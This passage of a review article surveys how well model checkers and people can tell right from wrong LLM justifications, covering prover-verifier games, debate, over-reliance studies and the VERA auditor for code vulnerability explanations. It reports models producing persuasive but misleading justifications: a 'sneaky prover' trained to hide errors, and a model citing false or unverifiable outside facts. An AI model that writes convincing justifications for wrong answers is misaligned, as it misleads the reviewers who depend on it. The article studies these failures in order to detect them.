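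The checker saw either no explanation, the original, a harmless paraphrase, or one of two corrupted versions. One corruption swapped a key name, date or place for an incompatible one, and the other made the explanation point to a different answer. The table shows how often the checker's judgement of support differed from its judgement with the original explanation.

| Checker | Harmless paraphrase | Corrupted explanation |
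|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, told to check the explanation | 1–4% | 34–55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, asked only about the answer | 0–2.5% | 10–22% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0% | 75–77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2–8% |

The last three rows come from only 100 of the questions. Repeating the DeepSeek V4 Flash test with identical inputs changed 1.5% of the judgements, so the effect of a harmless paraphrase is hardly more than noise. Corruption had a much larger effect, even when the prompt didn't mention the explanation.

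Zhang and Wu also checked a sample of the corrupted explanations by hand and found 42 that were properly corrupted. In 13 of these cases, the answer was still right but the checker rejected it because of the bad explanation. In 16, the checker accepted the answer and explanation despite the corruption. In a separate sample, a person who couldn't see the model's judgement reviewed 10 corrupted explanations that the model had accepted, and accepted only one.

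Whether the 13 rejections were mistakes depends on what the reviewer wanted to know. If the checker is judging the answer and explanation together, it is correct to reject a right answer with a false explanation. But a developer who sees only the verdict "unsupported" may dismiss a real bug because the report misnamed a variable.

Asking the checker to judge the answer and the explanation separately largely solves this problem. Zhang and Wu tested this on 100 questions. With corrupted explanations, the checker still accepted 84% to 90% of the answers but only 11% to 12% of the explanations. When asked for a single judgement, the same checker had accepted about 65% of these cases. Swapped names and dates are fairly easy to catch because they contradict a passage the checker can see, and a misreading of how data moves through a program would probably be harder. Still, a team could ask for separate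 judgements of the verdict and the root cause with almost no extra effort.

Showing the checker the original explanations changed the accuracy of its final answers by at most one percentage point on each collection. A reviewer could therefore ask the checker for a verdict on the code before showing it the justification, so that a misleading explanation can't affect the verdict, and then ask about the justification separately.

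Corrupting the explanations barely affected DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Zhang and Wu suggest that it may judge from the passages whether the answer is supported and largely ignore the explanation. If so, its approval would be evidence about the answer but little evidence of whether the explanation was true.

### Which answers are easiest to check

Some answers are easier to check than others, no matter who checks them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They measured separately how often a checker accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

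Checkers recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers because their own solution was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the checker's own solution in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often checkers caught wrong answers.

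Whether a checker rejected a wrong answer depended heavily on which model had written it. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share errors, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

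Lu and colleagues found that a misreading of code can carry through an explanation in the same way. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for a checker to find. In the invented example, a checker that accepted 83% of wrong answers would reduce the share of errors only from 20% to about 18%.

A stronger checker helps in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve such problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also note that another team found checkers from a different model family particularly effective, which fits the evidence on shared errors.

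### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers could train models to write justifications that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions less legible, and people with limited time found them hard to evaluate.

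The game has two players, a large model called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier. The prover writes a solution z to a problem x, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1 for how likely z is to be correct. The prover tries to get a high score in both of its roles, writing correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from every earlier round. The prover then trains against the updated verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one gets a higher reward.

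Kirchner and colleagues adapt the two requirements of an interactive proof to their game. The game is complete if the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and score 1. It is sound if every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind scores 0. They prove that, if the prover can learn any strategy, these conditions hold exactly when the game has a certain kind of equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy. Real models only approximate this ideal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular solution is correct.

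In the experiments, the verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with limited time judged its solutions correctly more often. This is encouraging because the prover had trained only against a small model, not people.

The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler as training went on, and people judged its solutions less accurately. The same training produces a model that is better at defending wrong answers, so the benefit to a reader depends on the model staying in its helpful role.

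The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness (60% against 80%, according to Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this drop a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee try to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer.

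With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9% right. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately. The translator also has to write solutions supporting the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total, so a well-organised solution doesn't show that its answer is right.

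Both games would need changes for code review. They count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, even if the steps are wrong. That works reasonably well in arithmetic, where a bad method seldom gives the right number. But a verdict of "vulnerable" is often right by luck, and a game that rewarded only verdicts could train a model to write convincing explanations of the wrong root cause. Training on real vulnerabilities with known root causes might avoid this, although the verifier would then have to judge the cause as well as the verdict.

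### Having models argue opposite sides

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw they wouldn't have found alone once the opposing model points it out. When a single model justifies its answer, there is no opposing model to point out flaws.

The experiments that Kirchner and colleagues review have mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained models as debaters and judges, which made the debaters more convincing and the judges more accurate. Also in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time and the right one otherwise. In 2024, Khan and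 colleagues trained models only to be persuasive, and the models' arguments helped both human and model judges who lacked expertise.

These experiments mainly used questions about a fictional story, with verified quotations from the text as evidence. As Kirchner and colleagues point out, the debaters' advantage was having information the judge lacked. A code reviewer usually has the code and needs help understanding it, so a verified quotation is less useful. For example, a quotation can show that a length check exists, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it checks the right variable.

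A debate about code is uneven, because the model arguing "vulnerable" can win with a single input, while the model arguing "safe" has to account for every possible input. Debate also doesn't protect against errors that both models make. For example, if both mistake a length check on the email for one on the name, neither will tell the judge that the name's length is unchecked.

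## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

A person usually makes the final decision on whether to merge a change or act on a vulnerability report. Researchers who study how people use AI advice call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. A justification that makes people more willing to accept any answer reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. An experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong answers to show whether a justification helps people tell them apart.

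Most experiments of this kind use exam problems, general-knowledge questions or puzzles, where the researchers know the right answer. Only a few have tested programmers on code.

### Exam answers with and without explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports such an experiment with 125 people who had finished high school. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of their basic pay.

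Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation supporting the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations.

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Correct judgements |
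|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 60.4% |

The likelihood ratio here is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong ones.

The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation. But summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw full traces made as many correct judgements as people who saw two-sided explanations. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from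 wrong ones.

The groups were also small, with about 100 judgements behind each acceptance rate. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% therefore amounts to about seven judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests. None of the explanations helped much. The best groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and people with two-sided explanations still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

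Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged answers correctly less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

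The effect of two-sided explanations also varied with prior knowledge. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who saw a two-sided explanation. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% without an explanation and 56.7% with a two-sided one. These subgroups are even smaller, but arguments on both sides could plausibly help a newcomer to a codebase more than they help the person who wrote it.

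A reviewer could get a two-sided explanation of a vulnerability report by asking the model for the strongest reasons to doubt its verdict. If the model found a length check but discounted it, the reasons for doubt would probably mention the check, and the reviewer could read it. But a check the model missed would be absent from both sides, as in a debate between models.

### A score for how well readers can judge

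Acceptance rates don't show whether a reader needed the justification. Zhu and colleagues propose a score that accounts for this. They define error verifiability as how well a justification lets a reader tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

Accuracy alone would be as misleading here as it is for model checkers, because a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. Some answers are also easy to judge without a justification, so judging those correctly doesn't show that the justification helped.

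Zhu and colleagues therefore collect two judgements of each answer. For one, the rater sees only the question and the answer. For the other, the rater also sees the justification. Write G = 1 for a right answer and G = 0 for a wrong one. Write c₀ = 1 if the rater judged correctly without the justification, and cⱼ = 1 if the rater judged correctly with it. G and c₀ sort the answers into four cells, and the score for a cell is the average of cⱼ within it. For wrong answers that the rater had accepted, for example:

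v_FP = E[cⱼ | G = 0, c₀ = 0]

The balanced score is the mean of the four:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The table gives the scores of two models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Cell | Answer | Judgement without the justification | What a good justification does | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the error | 0.595 | 0.073 |
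| TN | Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the rejection in place | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | Shows that the answer is right | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| TP | Right | Accepted | Leaves the acceptance in place | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| v_bal | | | | 0.804 | 0.569 |

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in both cells for wrong answers and 1 in both cells for right ones, which gives a v_bal of 0.5 however accurate the model is. DeepSeek-V3's v_bal is close to 0.5. It solved 95.9% of the problems, compared with 77.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but its justifications rarely helped raters notice its errors. When raters had accepted one of its wrong answers without the justification, they rejected it only 7% of the time when they saw the justification.

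The raters in that table were three small commercial models, because collecting enough human judgements would have taken too long. To see whether people judge similarly, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and English. The researchers chose 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten for each cell. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them.

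The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is four judgements out of 152 in each setting, so the justifications may have done no harm, but they clearly didn't help much. These students could evidently work out most of the problems themselves. When the model raters had to answer without reasoning first, the justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Their judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5), so a v_bal from model raters is a rough guide to what people would do.

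### More accurate models, more convincing errors

Across seven models and five collections of mathematics and factual questions, more accurate models often had lower v_bal scores. Most of the difference came from cases where the answer was wrong. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that checkers have more trouble rejecting stronger models' wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues describe the trend as consistent, but it has exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest v_bal of the seven (0.833) while solving 90.3% of the problems. The trend may also have causes other than the quality of the justifications. A model that solves 96% of a collection probably fails mainly on the problems that are hardest to judge. The model raters could also reason before judging a bare answer but had to respond at once when given a justification, which may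 explain some of their lost accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also measured v_bal for two small models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after training on example answers and again after preference optimisation. On GSM8K, the score fell from 0.854 to 0.823 for Tulu and from 0.799 to 0.782 for OLMo. On the other three collections in this comparison, it rose for both models.

The four cells show a more regular pattern than the overall score does. In all eight comparisons, raters became less likely to stick with a correct rejection and more likely to accept a right answer that they had rejected without the justification. For wrong answers that raters had accepted, the score fell in six of the eight, including a drop from 0.717 to 0.602 for Tulu on GSM8K. Preference optimisation seems to have made the justifications more convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, much as the one-sided explanations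 were for the exam problems. v_bal then rose or fell depending on which effect was larger.

### Adding information to a justification

Making justifications easier to read did not reliably help when Zhu and colleagues tried turning them into numbered steps, making the language more precise and cutting repetition. On GSM8K, each of these rewrites lowered v_bal for all three models tested. On the other collections, the effects were small and mixed.

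In one experiment, researchers rewrote justifications to sound uncertain, starting with those where the model was least confident. If the model had been less confident when it was wrong, hedging only some of the justifications should have worked best. In most settings, hedging all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually under 0.02.

Two other methods raised v_bal, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For mathematics, *reflect-and-rephrase* has a model compare the response with several other responses to the same problem, then rewrite the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083, with most of the improvement on wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, the rewritten justifications made right answers slightly harder to confirm. The method didn't reliably help on factual questions, perhaps because comparing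 several unsupported claims doesn't show which is true.

For factual questions, *oracle-rephrase* splits the justification into separate claims and sends each one to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rewritten justification has a visible note wherever that model finds a claim false or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. The notes help the reader only to the extent that the stronger model is right. The tests didn't cover code, but the same layout would suit a code review. Each claim that someone had checked against the source could have a note beside it giving the result.

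### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. They think this is why so many explanations fail to help.

They support this with a survey of 29 experiments on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, detecting fake reviews and answering trivia questions. They looked for complementary performance, where a person working with an AI does better than either alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the experiments didn't let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those, people didn't achieve complementary performance. In the other three they did, but they also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five experiments, the explanations did let people verify the answer,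 and people achieved complementary performance in all five.

Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results, so their survey is suggestive evidence for their theory rather than a strong test of it. The theory does explain why some experiments seem to show a benefit from explanations that nobody could check. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that leads the person to follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they check nothing.

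*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how the effort needed to check an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid.

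With easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. With harder mazes, they accepted wrong answers less often when they had an explanation. They also did so less often when the explanation was easier to follow and when the pay for correct answers was higher. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

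Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh effort against reward, often without being aware of it, when choosing whether to do a task alone, check the AI's explanation or just accept its answer. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as doing the task, which made accepting the answer tempting. For example, someone checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer has to read the passage, and by then could have answered the question.

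The effort needed to check an answer explains much of the difference between the results. The participants in the exam study couldn't check a page of unfamiliar physics with reasonable effort, so the explanation could influence them mainly by sounding right. The 19 students could solve most of their problems without help, so a justification saved them little effort. A highlighted path through a hard maze is easy to check and shows whether the answer is right. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Showing sources, which readers can look up, reduced reliance on the wrong answers.

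Some experiments have tried other ways to make people think harder, such as making them wait before they could see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the correct advice. These measures make people put in more effort without making the answer easier to verify.

In code review, a reference to a particular line is quick to check, but checking it may not show whether the verdict is correct. In the `sprintf` case, a developer could have confirmed in seconds that the function called `sprintf` and been no closer to finding the out-of-bounds read. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with a maze that has three exits, where the AI says which exit is nearest and draws the path to it. The path is easy to trace, but it doesn't show how far away the other two exits are. Fok and Weld predict that this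 explanation wouldn't help, but that one showing the shortest path to every exit would. A justification for "safe" that covers only one length check has the same problem, because the reader still has to examine every other way into the function.

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Fok and Weld point out that the person may then reject a correct answer, and that even someone who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. This is a problem in security work, where a correct "vulnerable" verdict often comes with the wrong root cause.

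They also object to treating every case where a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI as a bad decision. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and that decision is still reasonable in the rare case where the AI is wrong. They would rather judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. By that standard, a tool's track record on similar code matters to a reviewer at least as much as the text of any one report.

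### Programmers judging model-written claims

The most direct test on code is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to judge postconditions written by a model, some correct and some incorrect. A postcondition is a statement of what must be true when a function finishes, such as "the returned list is in ascending order", and can serve as part of a specification.

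The programmers recognised correct postconditions 74% of the time but did much worse on incorrect ones. Natural-language explanations made no overall difference to their accuracy, but the quality of the explanation mattered. With a poor explanation, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times the odds with a good one. For example, if programmers with good explanations were right 70% of the time, those with poor ones would be right about 58% of the time. Poor explanations also made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

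Ten other developers thought aloud while they judged postconditions, and many compared each clause with the function's documentation. This comparison can miss errors. Suppose a function's documentation states that it returns an item's position in a list, and the postcondition requires that the result is never negative. The two seem to agree, but the postcondition is wrong if the function returns −1 when the item is missing. A reader would have to look at the code or try that case to find the error.

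*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) studied whole pull requests. The 34 participants all knew some Python, and about half worked as developers. Each participant decided whether to accept nine small changes to a collection of Python algorithms, with a recommendation from GPT-4o for each change. For three changes they saw only the recommendation, for three they also saw review comments, and for three they also saw comments and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

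| What participants saw | Agreed with the recommendation | Average trust, out of 5 | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| With review comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| With comments and detailed explanations | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Two of these differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People agreed more often when they saw review comments than when they saw only the recommendation, and they trusted the system more with detailed explanations than with none. Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations may have lowered agreement by giving people more to object to. One participant overruled the recommendation after noticing that the explanation seemed to contradict it.

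The experiment can't show whether explanations help people notice errors, because GPT-4o's recommendation matched the project's actual decision in all nine cases. The comments may have helped participants understand the changes or simply persuaded them, in which case they would also have raised agreement with wrong recommendations. A bug in the program that assigned changes to conditions made some combinations more common than others, so the changes themselves may account for part of the differences between conditions. Gao and colleagues propose a larger experiment that combines each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

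Model-written reviews also affect what people look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a controlled study in which such reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. A respondent to a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared a related effect, that reviewers would assume the bot had flagged every problem. A reviewer who assumes this treats the lack of a comment as a verdict that the code is safe, and that verdict has no justification to check.

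Experiments on security findings are still small. In a preliminary study for *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 20 students and professionals judged whether reported vulnerabilities were real, as a reviewer has to do. The reports came from Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Each person judged five reports with model-written explanations and five with the output of a baseline tool. With only 100 judgements for each tool, the study could detect only a large effect. Participants also worked from screenshots, so they couldn't follow an attacker's input into other files.

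### Security analysts

Studies of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, mostly describe how analysts use models. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, but made the decisions themselves. The other tested incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts who worked with a model could produce more readable summaries with less effort. Neither study measured how often analysts noticed a wrong verdict.

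Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) usually complain about the number of false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about missing attacks because they rely on the models too much. An analyst who investigates a false alarm eventually learns that it was false, but one who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict may not find out until the attack does damage, and so has little chance to learn which of the model's explanations to doubt.

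## Can a program check the steps of a written justification?

A program could do some of the checking that people find too laborious, but prose is hard to check automatically. If a model writes "the entry is released early, so the later access is unsafe", a program cannot reliably tell which variable, line and path the sentence refers to. Several research groups therefore have the model record its reasoning in fixed fields, such as "line 14 frees `e`", which a program can compare with the source code.

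There are two things to check. The claims have to be true of the code, and together they have to support the verdict. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, write these as two implications:

code semantics ⇒ claims

claims ⇒ verification condition

The verification condition is whatever must hold for the answer to be right. Sistla and colleagues tried this on 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. For such a bug, the claims must identify a variable with no value, a place where the program uses a value, and a flow of data from that variable to that place.

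A model explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. In further calls, the model converted each explanation into logical facts, and a program tested whether the facts met the condition. The program confirmed 18 of the 88 valid explanations, or 36 when the researchers ran the last step of the conversion five times and pooled the facts. According to the researchers, it never confirmed an invalid one. When it failed to confirm a valid explanation, it was usually because the conversion had dropped some of the explanation's facts.

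This program tested only the second implication. Sistla and colleagues left the first, that the claims are true of the code, for future work, so a false claim could pass if it supported the conclusion. The bugs they tested were also unusually well confirmed, because a tool had already caught each of them in a running program.

Filling in a template can help a model even if no program reads the result. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to judge, without running the code, whether two patches would give the same test results. With an ordinary prompt, it judged 78.2% of 170 difficult pairs correctly. With a template that required premises, a trace for every test and a conclusion, it judged 88.8% correctly, but took nearly three times as many steps. In one case, both patches seemed to print the last two digits of a year. While filling in the template,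 the model looked up the function `format` and found that the project had its own version, which fails when it receives a number.

Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, but it isn't the kind of evidence a checker can confirm, because the model fills in all the fields and nothing outside the model tests them.

### A record of memory states

Hu and colleagues, whose audit of explanations came up earlier, built a checker that does compare the model's claims with the code. They call it VERA, for Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor. Their main example is a use-after-free, a bug in which a program frees a piece of memory and then uses it anyway. The C function in the example removes an entry `e` from a cache:

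1. It looks up `e` and stops if there is no such entry.
2. It calls `cache_remove`, which deletes the entry's key from an index but doesn't free the entry. An outdated comment beside the call says that it "removes entry e".
3. It lowers the entry's reference count, which records how many parts of the program still use the entry.
4. If the count is now zero, it frees the entry and its name, then writes the name to a log.

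The bug is in the fourth step, where the function reads the name after freeing it. A model correctly called the function vulnerable, but it placed the bug in the third step because it took the comment to mean that `cache_remove` frees the entry. The same comment misled a model judge that read the explanation.

VERA has the first model track whether each piece of memory is NULL (not yet allocated), ALLOC (in use) or FREED. All pointers to the same memory share its state. These states define several weaknesses exactly. A use-after-free is any access to FREED memory, and a double free is a second attempt to free it. A memory leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to ALLOC memory.

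The model then completes a record with four blocks.

| Block | What the model records | What it recorded in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Variables, their starting states, operations on memory, and pointers that share memory | The pointer `e`, a free by `cache_remove` and a read of the reference count, but not the real frees or the log entry |
| Trace | Possible paths, and the state changes along them in order | `e` becomes ALLOC at the lookup and FREED at `cache_remove`, and then the function reads it |
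| Properties | Whether each type of weakness is present | Use-after-free is present |
| Conclusion | The verdict and the rule that the code breaks | Vulnerable, because of the use-after-free |

The verdict follows from the trace. The trouble is the false claim about `cache_remove`, which is now in a field of its own.

VERA audits the record in eight stages. Two rely mainly on a model, and a third relies partly on one.

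| Stage | What it checks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The listed variables and operations are in the code, and the list leaves none out | Program |
| 2. Assumptions | Claims rest on the code provided and not on names, comments or conventions | Model |
| 3. Paths | Every path that the trace uses is one that the record declares | Program |
| 4. Dead code | No step relies on code that can never run, such as a block under `if (0)` | Program |
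| 5. Trace coverage | The trace doesn't skip a listed operation on a variable it is following | Program |
| 6. State changes | Each operation changes the state correctly and in the right order | Program |
| 7. Aliases | A state change reaches every pointer to the same memory | Model |
| 8. Verdict | The trace, the properties and the verdict agree | Program, with a model for the written rationale |

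In the example, stage 1 reports the missing frees and the missing log entry. Stage 2 reports the assumption about `cache_remove`, and stage 6 rejects the change to FREED because nothing in the code shows that the call frees anything. A reviewer who sees these reports can find out whether the call does so by reading one short function.

Some stages check less than their names suggest. As Hu and colleagues describe it, stage 3 compares the trace with the record's own list of paths, not with the source. If the code takes a branch when a pointer is null but the record declares the opposite condition, stage 3 will not catch the error. An older system, *LLMDFA* (2024), goes further by collecting the conditions along each path and testing whether they can all hold at once, so it can discard a path that the program could never take.

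VERA works on an extract of the source and doesn't need to compile it, which makes it easy to use on unfamiliar projects. As a result, though, stage 1 reliably recognises only explicit calls to known memory functions such as `malloc` and `free`. It treats operations inside functions whose code isn't available to it as warnings.

### What the manual audit found

To show why such a checker is needed, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations from four models. The models had judged 64 C functions with a use-after-free bug, along with the patched versions.

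| Model | Correct verdicts | Called both versions vulnerable | Cited outside facts | Made unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

The models named the right type of weakness for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Sonnet 5 often supported its verdicts with claims about things outside the code, such as a CVE number or a known fix, and the experts found 61% of these claims wrong. It called both the vulnerable and the patched version of one Linux kernel function vulnerable, citing the same CVE each time. For another function, it answered "not vulnerable" because of what it called an accepted kernel convention, which wasn't in the code it had been given.

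The published table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts in this audit came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The table's 61% is the share of Sonnet 5's cited outside facts that were wrong, across all its verdicts, right or wrong. If each response that cited outside facts made one such claim, about 27% of Sonnet 5's responses contained a false one. Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives about 61% if no response had both problems, but the same sum for the other three models is at most 21% to 28%. The text also says that models called both versions vulnerable in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%.

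The unverifiable claims are still a good reason to check explanations, because a reader has to look outside the code to find out whether they are true.

### Planting errors to test the checker

A checker also needs testing, which requires records with known errors. Experts can find these by reading, but this is slow. The alternative is fault injection, in which a tester takes a record that seems sound, changes one thing to make it wrong, and sees whether the checker detects the error. Software developers use the same method, called mutation testing, to evaluate their tests.

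*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies the method to model judges of class diagrams, which show how the parts of a program relate. It concludes that planted errors and human annotation complement each other, because a judge may do well on one test and badly on the other. The method is hard to apply to free-form explanations because a program can't easily find a particular claim and make it false. In a VERA record, a program can delete a state change, add a variable that doesn't exist or reverse the verdict.

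Hu and colleagues planted errors in records written by Sonnet 5 in 13 ways, producing 2,768 altered records. They compared VERA with three models that checked the same records in the same eight stages. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that VERA and each model caught in the stages that VERA runs mostly or entirely by program. The ranges cover five types of weakness.

| Stage | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
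|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 53–68 | 53–75 | 69–79 | 98–100 |
| 3. Paths | 100 | 68–75 | 42–64 | 99–100 |
| 4. Dead code | 44–91 | 20–35 | 22–55 | 100 |
| 5. Trace coverage | 59–71 | 10–44 | 63–79 | 94–100 |
| 6. State changes | 100 | 0–50 | 62–91 | 100 |
| 8. Verdict | 100 | 86–100 | 75–94 | 89–100 |

VERA did best where the check is a simple comparison. A program that looks up a path label in a list will always detect when the label isn't there, while GPT-4.1 missed at least a quarter of such errors. VERA's false-alarm rate in these stages was at most 5%, compared with up to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.

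Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the model judges on every stage that a program runs. But in their table, Mistral Large beat VERA on stages 1 and 5, catching nearly all the planted errors with a false-alarm rate of 2% or less. They attribute Mistral's high scores to flagging too much, which fits stages 3, 4 and 8 but not stages 1 or 5. They also write that VERA caught 91.5% of planted errors in stage 5, while their table gives 59% to 71%. The lower figures are safer to use until someone explains the difference.

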